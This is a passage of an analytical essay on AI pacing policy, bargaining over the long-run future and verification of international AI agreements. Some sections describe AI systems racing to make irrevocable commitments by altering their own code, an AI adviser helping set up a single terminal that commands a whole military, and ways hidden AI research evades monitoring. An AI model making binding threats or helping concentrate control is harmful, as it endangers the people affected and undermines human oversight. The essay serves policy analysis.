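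A wait repeated for every model adds up to so little because researchers can keep using the old model while they wait. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it three times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company gets through 120 days' worth of unassisted research instead of 180. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 60 days' worth in 20 days, so each wait delays the company by only 20 days.

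In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) makes a rougher calculation that ignores this. He supposes that Anthropic builds six more generations of models before it can no longer stop them, and that nothing happens during each wait. Six 14-day waits would then delay development by 84 days. With the invented research speeds above, the delay would be 28 days. Häggström finds even 84 days hopelessly inadequate, and thinks six generations may be far too many.

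These delays are also shorter than the extra year or two Amodei said in September he hoped for. If Lifland is right, the proposed law would add less than half a year, and Anthropic's trial would add about a month at most. An agency could extend the waiting period, and Lifland recommends making it longer.

A few months would be useful for reflection if people were willing to defer to their AI advisers. Four weeks is nearly enough for the one-month constitutional convention that Forethought proposed, and five months would leave time to extend it. But if people need ten years to deliberate, or a lifetime to change their values, any of these measures would help very little.

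### Did waiting cost the companies anything?

If slowing down was good for business, we can learn little from these delays about whether companies will accept losses in order to wait. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, a December Axios article. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

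Both suspicions have some basis. A company worth more than a trillion dollars could pay for licensed testing and resident evaluators more easily than a new one could. Amodei also openly says that being careful has commercial rewards. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

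Investors didn't seem alarmed by the delay either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The shares had been volatile since the company went public eleven days earlier, so one morning's rise is weak evidence, but it suggests that shareholders will not always punish a company for a short pause.

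The accusation of regulatory capture fits the waiting period less well. A company couldn't use its best new model for research until the period ended, so the rule would hold the leaders back most and give companies with weaker models time to catch up. Anthropic would be limiting its main advantage, unless it expected to fall behind.

Companies lost fairly little ground through the delays they chose for themselves. If an AI company stopped growing altogether for six weeks while an equally large rival doubled every three months, its share of their combined resources would fall from 50% to 42%. If it lost only the three days in Lifland's estimate, it would still have 49%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would set a company back more, and Amodei wants the law to impose that wait on everyone.

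Häggström takes the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign that Anthropic won't accept the longer wait unless its competitors do too. He is probably right, although a company trying out a new procedure might start with a short version anyway. If competition explains the gap, Amodei is in much the same position as Alice, because he is taking a shorter wait even though he thinks a longer one would be better for everyone.

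### What can one company do alone?

A company that stops can delay the most advanced AI only until the next company catches up. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for six months while nobody else slows down, it delays more capable AI by three months and spends the other three falling behind. A company in second place that stopped alone might not delay it at all. Lifland's estimates are therefore optimistic if only one company follows the waiting period.

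In November, people who worry about AI argued over whether a company should stop anyway. They called the policy of stopping and warning the public SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander opposes it as the main strategy, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him explaining what he would prefer. He would most like everyone to pause, including governments. Failing that, he would like the companies that care most about alignment to pause. If neither is possible, he wants those companies to build as large a lead as they can and use it to make their systems safe.

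In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker also argues that companies need a lead to be careful, because monitoring models and delaying risky work are expensive. He says that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that this plan is effectively the same as a plain race for dominance. In both, he writes, people decide that they are the good guys and must therefore build powerful AI first. If several companies think this way, they will all speed up to have time to be careful later. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the Race to the Top in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), where he argues that by racing to superintelligence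 while setting a good example, Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy both.

Decker is right that a company that stops for good would lose its influence over the others, but his argument is much weaker against a pause with an end date. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which one company publicly stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and invites other companies to join. If they don't, it resumes the research. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition that suits every company.

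A pause like this limits how much the company can lose. It also gives rivals that are racing only out of fear a chance to stop. If a rival has said for months that it would slow down if others did, it would have to explain why it was carrying on. Evaluators inside the company could confirm that the pause was real, which would be more convincing than the company's word. Companies can pause without breaking antitrust law as long as each makes its own decision.

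A company that pauses will find it hard to decide whether the pause has worked. Suppose Alice's company pauses for a month, and Bob's responds by postponing one training run while continuing the rest of its research. Alice has to judge whether Bob is starting to follow her or just making a gesture. Irving warns that companies don't usually act on evidence this ambiguous. Alice's investors will want her to conclude it was a gesture, and her researchers may be keen to get back to work.

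## Must time for reflection be agreed before the transition?

AI companies' self-imposed delays in 2026 lasted weeks or months, and none bound a rival. A longer pause would need an agreement. Alice and Bob would also need a narrower agreement, even if their AI systems can compete for them. They could make it now, when they know little about what they are dividing, or later, when they know more but one of them may no longer need the other.

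### Agreeing while nobody knows who will win

Christiano thinks Alice and Bob permanently lose the chance to make a fair deal once they know who will end up stronger. Suppose again that each has a 50% chance of ending up with 90% of the resources, while the loser gets 10%. Each expects 50% on average, so it may seem that agreeing to an even split would change nothing.

But most people care less about extra resources once they have a lot. Suppose Alice values every tripling of her share equally. Going from 10% to 30% is then worth as much to her as going from 30% to 90%, so the gamble is worth the same to her as a guaranteed 30%. An even split guarantees her 50%, so she gladly accepts it, and Bob does too for the same reason.

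Suppose they wait and Bob wins. His preferences haven't changed, but an even split would now leave him 40 points worse off, and he no longer needs it as protection against losing. Alice still wants the split but has little to offer in return.

Between these extremes, the deal gets worse gradually.

| Chance that Alice wins | Least she would accept | Least Bob would accept | What a deal leaves for them to share |
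|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 70% | 47% | 19% | 34% |
| 90% | 72% | 12% | 15% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | Nothing |

Alice would still agree to an even split until her chance of winning passed about 73%.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the United States and China each have 10 units of resources and race to superintelligence. The winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. At even odds, each side values the race as highly as a guaranteed 100 units, but an even split would give it 5,000. If one side's chance of winning rises to 90%, a deal still leaves about 60% of the total to share, but at 99% it leaves only 9%.

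Forethought also shows that, if both sides agree on the odds, this surplus shrinks on average with every delay. The side that is behind should want to settle at once. The leader has some reason to wait, because its position without a deal improves on average, but the other side can offer it a larger share of today's larger surplus.

The argument resembles the "veil of ignorance" in philosophy. John Harsanyi argued that people who didn't know what position they would have in society would choose the arrangement with the most welfare overall, while John Rawls thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off. Alice and Bob are only partly ignorant, since each already knows a good deal about their own strengths.

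The result assumes that Alice and Bob both dislike risk. If Alice values every star equally, as someone might who wants to create as many happy lives as possible, an even split is worth exactly as much to her as the gamble. The result also assumes that they roughly agree on the odds. If each thinks they have an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 58%, and no division can satisfy both. Accurate advisers should make such overconfidence rarer, though Alice and Bob may each know things that the other's adviser doesn't.

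Third, the promise must hold when the winner is strong enough to break it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a credible commitment to cooperate if the other side does can be enough to start cooperation. But it also argues that probably no realistic commitment between states would be strong enough once a state believed its survival was at stake.

Rendall and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the balance of power, and the fear of being overtaken, could also be severely destabilising. Alice and Bob therefore have the most reason to be nervous of each other when they also have the most to gain from a fair deal.

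### Deals that reflection would spoil

Reflection removes a different kind of ignorance, about what is valuable, and some deals depend on that ignorance too. In an example from Forethought, Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that the best world is the one with the most total welfare. She believes each unit of resources will do 100 times as much good if that is true. Ben values resources equally either way, and each of them has 50 units.

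Ben promises Ava all his resources if this moral view turns out to be right, and Ava promises Ben 6 units if it doesn't. Ben's expected resources rise slightly, from 50 to 50.4. By her own reckoning, Ava expects to do nearly twice as much good, about 1,040 instead of 545. If they had waited until an AI system settled the question, one of them would have refused the deal.

So insisting that everyone reflect before making any deals has a drawback even when nobody is racing. Ava and Ben would also need a way to decide which view had won. Forethought suggests asking an AI model they both trust a question whose wording they have agreed on in advance.

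### Facts that nobody can undo

An early agreement would also stop Bob from changing the situation before talks begin. Forethought has examined how the first country to industrialise space could use orbital interceptors to shoot down rivals' rockets at launch. It estimates that a system covering today's launch sites would cost about $150 billion to $390 billion to set up. Over 20 years, the cost would be comparable to that of the missile defence system the United States is already pursuing.

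Rivals could overwhelm the interceptors with rapid launches, destroy them, or threaten war on Earth. Forethought estimates about a 5% chance that an early start in space leads to complete domination, about an 85% chance that it leads to a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still overcome, and about a 10% chance that the balance of power in space reflects the one on Earth.

On these estimates, most early leads would not be permanent, which weakens the case for settling everything in advance. But a 5% chance of permanent domination is high enough to justify an early ban on locking others out. The ban would be easier to agree on before anyone had the interceptors.

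### Commitment races

If Alice and Bob both expect to bargain later, each can gain by making an irrevocable demand now. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, explains this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

Suppose Bob permanently programs his AI systems to fight unless he gets 70% of the stars. If Alice finds this out while she is still free to choose, her adviser will tell her that 30% is better than a war. If she had made the same commitment first, Bob would have got the 30%. She loses by thinking longer even if Bob's resources don't grow in the meantime. Kokotajlo points out that "first" here depends on whether Alice already knows about Bob's commitment when she makes her own, not on clock time.

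If two parties commit to claims that add up to 140% of the stars before learning about each other, they will fight a war that neither wanted. This can happen even if neither is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different formulas for a fair division. Each therefore sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and when they meet years later, their commitments lead to all-out war.

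Kokotajlo argues that AI systems face pressure to commit early, before they are wise enough to foresee this problem. They would do better as a group if they all learned more first, but each does better individually by committing sooner.

Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do it by altering its own code. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't make the threat binding.

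Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and nobody has shown that better AI would solve them. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, first argued that superintelligent systems could escape the problem by not simulating each other until they had committed. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the method might prevent disaster when the systems' demands are slightly incompatible.

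The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current AI models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It is also studying how early decisions about AI could close off those alternatives.

A simpler remedy is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. At the end of the delay, each side confirms or withdraws its demand, and can make its choice depend on what the others do. This resembles auctions designed to stop traders from gaining by being a few microseconds faster. However, a new race could develop over the final decision.

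Commitment races are a reason to agree early that nobody will make irrevocable demands. They are also a reason to distrust anyone who says that terms must be settled before it is too late, because that belief starts the race. Alice is safer with an agreement than with a commitment of her own, because an agreement takes effect only if Bob has seen the terms and accepted them.

### What early terms could get wrong

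The main objection to early deals is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough to. Forethought, which favours some such deals, compares this to letting children sign long-term employment contracts. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. People who are offered cash today for their claim to a distant star might make the same mistake.

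The worry is that Alice will agree to an even split and later see that she should have refused, even given what she knew at the time. This is different from losing a fair bet. If she only learns that she would have won, she was unlucky but made no mistake.

On the earlier figures, she values racing as much as a guaranteed 30%, so the deal is better for her than racing unless bad terms waste at least two fifths of the value of her half. In Forethought's example of the United States and China, each side could waste 98% of its half and still do no worse than by racing. That is hard to believe as advice, and it follows from assuming that the loser gets almost nothing and that the winner cares little about most of what it wins. Someone who values every star equally wouldn't accept even 1% waste to get an even split.

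Mistakes also matter less if people can correct them. If Alice and Bob divide empty stars badly, they can trade later, but if they adopt a permanent constitution that forbids digital minds, they may be unable to undo it even after discovering that it was a terrible mistake. So the case for waiting is much stronger for decisions about how to use resources than about who owns them.

Waiting would also be less risky if AI systems could make agreements quickly. Christiano's best guess is that they will, and that these agreements will protect those who deliberate slowly. He expects AI systems to do so much thinking before anyone leaves the solar system that there will be plenty of time to bargain over space. He is more concerned about destructive technologies, which may require strong coordination long before then.

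### How well do AI systems bargain?

Researchers have begun to test AI systems in bargaining, though only in small games and markets. In the chip-trading game that Zhu and colleagues used, simulated all-AI groups achieved 59.5% of the maximum gains, about six percentage points more than groups of people. The agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed.

The AI agents also seem to have helped the people they traded with. When players could let an AI system act for them, even the trades that people proposed by hand created 3.1 units of value each, compared with about 2.7 when the AI system could only advise or comment. Zhu and colleagues think the AI's better offers raised the standard for everybody. If treaty negotiations worked the same way, Bob would gain from Alice's use of a good AI negotiator as well as from his own.

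A side with a weaker AI negotiator could end up with a worse treaty. In Anthropic's office market, the stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker one sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 11 ranked the weaker model's results higher. A side with a weaker negotiator might likewise sign a bad treaty and be satisfied with it. Equally good negotiators would remove this problem, but the other side may still treat an AI negotiator differently from a human one.

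In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 participants play a bargaining game. In each round, three players had 12 points to divide, and any two could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. Every player was human, but the researchers labelled some as AI to their opponents. Players didn't know their own labels.

In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round (£0.73 instead of £0.88). The others left them out of slightly more agreements, but most of the gap came from worse terms when they were included. They earned less even when all three players agreed to the deal. Players labelled as human who faced one opponent of each kind initially offered an average of 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI. The gap showed little sign of changing over ten rounds.

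Telling people that the AI represented a human made no clear difference. So if Alice sends an AI system to negotiate with people and Bob comes in person, she may get worse terms even if her system negotiates just as well. This disadvantage may largely disappear if everyone sends an AI system. Players earned £0.77 each when all three had AI labels, only slightly less than the £0.81 each when all three had human labels.

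In these experiments the players knew what they wanted, and the rules or the organisers enforced their bargains. A deal about the long-run future might have neither advantage. Better AI negotiators could find terms that Alice and Bob would never have thought of, but if Bob has already won, he will still need a reason to sign.

### Could the leader buy the time alone?

A country with a large enough lead may not need an agreement, because it can slow down and stay ahead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American AI models are around seven months ahead of China's. If that were the whole lead, the United States could stop for at most seven months before China caught up.

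Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States' more important lead is in computing power, at about nine to one. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this lets the American company do research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable AI. The speedup is less than proportional because some research has to happen in sequence.

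On that estimate, the American company could match its counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and running AI systems for customers. Even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers.

Suppose the United States could develop some dangerous capability in 12 months at full speed. If it slowed to China's speed, the work would take about 23 months and the American lead would stay the same. If it also used up its seven-month lead, it could take 30 months and finish at the same time as China. It would therefore gain 11 to 18 months.

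This assumes that China doesn't speed up or steal anything. Parrack warns that the lead is an illusion if China can copy American models or steal their weights, and that AI companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state. Slowing down would give the companies time to improve their security. China might also get around export controls, or pool its computing power when American companies couldn't.

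The estimate may be too pessimistic in one respect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they learn from would be less capable and there would be less worth stealing.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks the American lead is much too short. In a response to Amodei, Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the lead is "nowhere near that long". Lifland would have the United States pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

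Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They estimate that starting the cap in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, by about a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to set up something more durable.

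Parrack and Lifland can both be right, because Parrack asks whether the United States could slow down without losing its position and Lifland asks how long it would take to make AI safe. A year or so would be enough for reflection only if people let their advisers do most of the thinking.

The lead may still be useful in negotiations. Anthropic argues that the United States has the best chance of engaging China on safety if it defends its advantage in computing power, though the tighter export controls this involves would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. In the table above, a leader with a 90% chance of winning would insist on at least 72% of the resources. A follower who cared only about resources would accept the remaining 28%, but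 one determined not to be second would refuse. The longer a leader extends its lead, then, the harder it may be to find terms both accept.

A leader that gains time for reflection by itself also decides by itself how to use it. For example, if the United States has a year to think about the long-run future, it need not include anyone else in the discussion. Forethought worries that a single autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone, with no way for anyone to escape them.

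Power could also become concentrated inside the leading country. Forethought imagines a fully automated military in which thousands of officers each control part of the force. An AI system receives a lawful order to connect everything to a single terminal. Whoever holds that terminal, including a thief, can then command the whole military. A loyal adviser might help a president set up such a terminal for efficiency.

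Americans also don't yet know which of them might be able to take complete control of the government. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that virtually everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to do so. Once it is clearer who could, those people will resist the restrictions. So even a country that could slow down without its rivals' consent may need an early agreement among its own citizens.

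### Agreeing on the procedure first

Alice and Bob could agree now on how they will decide what to use the stars for and on what neither will do in the meantime, and leave the decision itself until later. Christiano leans toward this approach. He finds it hard to see how people could understand space well enough to agree on a division directly, and suggests that they might instead choose a way of deliberating and promise to accept its result.

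Forethought suggests some ways to limit the damage from early deals. For example, nobody could stake more than 10% of their eventual claim to future resources. Deals could cover only who owns something, not how they will use it. The parties could also let a future AI model cancel any deal it judged to be badly conceived.

However, a procedure can favour one side as much as any division of the stars. If Bob has more citizens and Alice has more computers, Bob will want to count votes by population and Alice by wealth. They could argue about this for as long as they would have argued about the stars. They would probably find it easier to agree on a date for the talks, or on giving both sides the same AI advisers.

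A more serious problem is that a procedure doesn't stop the balance of power from shifting before the parties use it. Forethought raises this problem for temporary agreements, since whoever is stronger when one expires will get better terms, so both sides may race to be stronger by then. If Alice and Bob agree only to hold talks in ten years, they still face the same gamble between 90% and 10%.

They could fix this by also guaranteeing the loser a minimum share. The table uses the original even odds and the same attitude to risk.

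| Minimum share for the loser | Winner's share | What the gamble is worth to each beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no agreement) | 90% | 30% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% |
| 30% | 70% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Guaranteeing each party at least 30% of the resources gives each of them about four fifths of the benefit of an even split. The winner gives up only 20 percentage points instead of 40, so they have less reason to break the agreement. The parties also don't have to decide anything about how to use the resources.

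Bans on irreversible acts need more care. If a ban on settling other stars lasts until both sides agree to lift it, whichever side prefers an empty universe can keep it that way forever, which makes the delay a form of lock-in. If the ban has a fixed end date, Bob can spend the whole period preparing to launch on the first day. A rule that shares out claims made after that date would make his preparations less valuable, but Alice and Bob would have to agree on the rule while the ban was still in force.

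Some decisions therefore need to come much earlier than others.

| Decision | When to make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum share for the loser | Before one side is clearly winning | The winner has little reason to offer it later |
| No irrevocable threats, and no locking rivals out of space | Before anyone can do either | One such act could end the bargaining |
| How to hold talks and settle disputes | Early, with a chance to revise it | A shift in power could make it harder to agree on fair rules |
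| What distant stars should contain | After reflection | A mistake may be permanent |

Christiano mentions two stranger options in case Alice and Bob run short of time even for this. They could cut themselves off from news of who is winning until they reach a fuller agreement. Or they could promise that, long after the competition ends, they will divide everything according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to if they had never learned the result. The prediction would depend on how the simulated Alice and Bob deliberated, so the real Alice and Bob would first need to agree on that process.

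The two sides need to agree on the most urgent terms before one of them becomes the clear favourite, which may happen before the transition or partway through it. In the first table, a shift from even odds to 70% reduces what a deal leaves to share only from 40% to 34%. Alice and Bob would therefore lose little by waiting briefly for better AI negotiators if they were confident that the odds would move slowly. But a single breakthrough could take the odds from 50% to 90%, so they would be safer agreeing on a rough minimum now and improving it later.

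## What would an agreement to wait require, and what could it cost?

Suppose Alice and Bob agree to leave the stars alone while they think about what to put there. They must still decide which actions to put off and for how long, who else must join, how each will find out if the other cheats, and what happens if one does.

The most detailed drafts of such an agreement concern AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. The table compares the treaty's main terms with invented ones for Alice and Bob.

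| What the parties must settle | Scher and colleagues | Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Acts to put off | Very large AI training runs, and research leading towards superintelligence | Launching probes to settle other stars |
| Length of the wait | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades | Ten years, then a vote |
| Members | The United States and China first, then nearly every country | Everyone able to launch |
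| Detecting breaches | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers | Telescopes, and inspectors at launch sites |
| Response to a breach | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupting the project | The cheat's new claims don't count |

An agreement's membership matters because the strongest outsider limits how long the members can wait. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years.

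The end of the wait is harder to specify. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a "Plan A" that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to the summary in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Instead of dates, Scher and colleagues prefer conditions, such as a several-year record of solving alignment problems. Because there is no test for reflection to pass, Alice and Bob would probably need a date that they could extend.

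### Counting chips

Inspectors can check limits on AI training because training takes so much hardware. A frontier model requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers an agreement under which every advanced chip has a unique identifier and governments report where each one is. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes sending inspectors into data centres, and cites as a precedent an arms treaty that allows a limited number of visits to count specific hardware.

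Scher and colleagues would ban any training run using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

Assuming, as a rough figure, that each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about two years to reach the banned level. A violator could reach it faster by linking many small clusters, which is one reason the treaty would also forbid research into training across scattered sites.

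The limits weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that needs a banned run today would need fewer than 10^22 operations and could be trained without approval. A single invention can also reduce the operations needed by as much as years of progress at this rate. The same source credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips.

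### A pause that gets harder to keep

Accurate chip counts don't guarantee that an agreement can last. Gan models a leading country and a follower that both pause, and asks whether each could still respond in time if the other secretly restarted.

1. The follower begins six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. Once the leader stops, there is less and less to copy, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up.
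2. Both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. Computing power doubles every six months, so a secret restart goes faster the later it begins. Two years into the pause, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months.
3. The less time the leader has to respond, the more closely it has to watch the follower. Once the response time falls below about 6.9 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

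| Version of the example | The pause is worth keeping until |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | month 18.9 |
| Both sides also do safety research that the other can verify | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never worth starting |

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration, so the exact number of months means little, but the reason for the decline seems sound. If so, one remedy would be to stop installing chips. Scher and colleagues note that if countries scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose a more permissive treaty so that people could keep using today's AI and governments would be willing to sign.

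An agreement between equals is more fragile. In Gan's example, a follower that started six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Alice and Bob are about equally strong, so they would have to watch each other more closely than the United States and China would.

### Why reflection is harder to check

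Research is much harder to inspect, since a lot of it is people thinking and trying things on a few computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that companies used less computing power than eight H100s provide to develop about half of the innovations behind two well-known AI models. A cluster that small is "effectively undetectable".

Scher lists 28 measures that could help anyway. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. They could station auditors inside AI companies, as US regulators have stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, or have AI systems screen the companies' code. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to find. It would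 also need skilled researchers, and only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But AI systems may soon do most of the research, and a copy of an AI system is much easier to hide than a team of scientists.

All these measures are meant to show that somebody isn't doing something. A promise to reflect is even harder to verify, because breaking it doesn't involve a detectable act like a forbidden launch. Bob could hold hearings, consult his adviser every morning and ignore everything he heard. To Alice, this would look the same as sincere reflection that didn't change his mind.

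Alice could ask to read Bob's conversations with his adviser. Scher's list includes monitoring AI systems' output to catch banned research. But Bob would probably think less freely if a rival were reading, and he would have good reason to keep some of his plans private. Alice can check procedure instead, for instance that the hearings took place, that Bob published his reasons, and that a year went by.

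So a workable agreement would forbid certain acts for a time and leave each side to do its own reflecting. This might be enough if Bob was hurrying only because he feared Alice. Once neither of them can launch, he loses nothing by using the time to think.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are far from any such agreement. In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei wrote that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

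China's government responded mostly to the second part. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying the United States was ahead and "whoever wins AI, wins". TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes a security consultant, John Strand, who doubted that limits on individual companies or countries would hold while both powers had strong reasons to keep going.

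Neither government rejects all talk of AI risk. Castillo and Chan note that Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, and that China's minister of state security wants a system for managing AI security risks set up faster. They also note that Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI governance at a meeting planned for 24 September. But it is hard to persuade a rival to slow down together while demanding that it stay behind. Beijing could reasonably ask whether the pause was meant to make everyone safer or to preserve an American lead.

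The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, requires much less of its members. According to The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Call doesn't require anyone to delay anything, so it leaves most of the terms in the first table unspecified.

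Governments could prepare for an agreement before they want one. IFP, an American think tank, proposes building a data centre that outsiders can fully verify, and using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to draft guidelines and prepare verification measures. It would define pacing as a conditional rule. Governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous, and companies would shift resources away from them only if a threshold is crossed. People tend to accept a limit more easily when it may never apply to them, so Alice and Bob could likewise agree now that both will wait once either can launch.

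Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how it might emerge if countries jointly shut down a dangerous AI system and took the incident as a warning. A similar warning about the need for reflection seems less likely, because people may not notice a hasty choice of values until it is too late.

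### Past agreements to wait

Governments and scientists have promised to wait before. Five of their agreements are useful comparisons.

| Agreement | What the parties put off | Length of the wait | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan treaties, 1913–14 | War, while a commission investigated the dispute | Up to a year per dispute | Countries hardly ever used the commissions |
| League of Nations Covenant, 1920 | War, until after a ruling or report on the dispute | Three months after the ruling or report | Japan and Italy attacked other members anyway |
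| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Nuclear tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | No firm end date after the first year | The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | New territorial claims, and disputes over old ones | As long as the treaty lasts | Still in force |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | Some experiments that combined genes from different organisms | Until a conference in February 1975 | No known breaches, then safety rules |

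William Jennings Bryan, the US secretary of state, believed that countries would fight less if they had to cool off first. He signed about 30 treaties under which neither side could go to war until a commission had reported on the dispute, though both were free to act as they chose afterwards. The first treaty, with El Salvador, also barred both sides from expanding their armed forces during the investigation, which would have stopped them from using the delay to prepare for war. Most of the later treaties left this out.

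Germany never signed a Bryan treaty, so none applied when the United States went to war with it in 1917. The United States and Chile were the first to use one of the treaties' commissions, around 1990, to settle compensation for an assassination in Washington. We can therefore learn little from the treaties about whether a cooling-off period can stop a country that is determined to fight.

The League of Nations tested the idea in practice. In 1925 it stopped a border war between Greece and Bulgaria, when the great powers agreed and neither country was strong enough to defy them. But when Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, the League's investigators took about a year to report, and by then Japan had set up a puppet state there. Italy clashed with Ethiopia in December 1934, spent much of the following year shipping troops to East Africa while diplomats discussed the dispute, and invaded in October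 1935. The League imposed sanctions but left out oil, and Italy won within eight months.

The nuclear test moratorium was a set of parallel promises, with no inspections or penalties. It lasted nearly three years while the three countries negotiated a permanent ban. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in 1960. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced it would resume testing, and over the next ten weeks it carried out dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It must have been preparing while the moratorium was in force. In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections.

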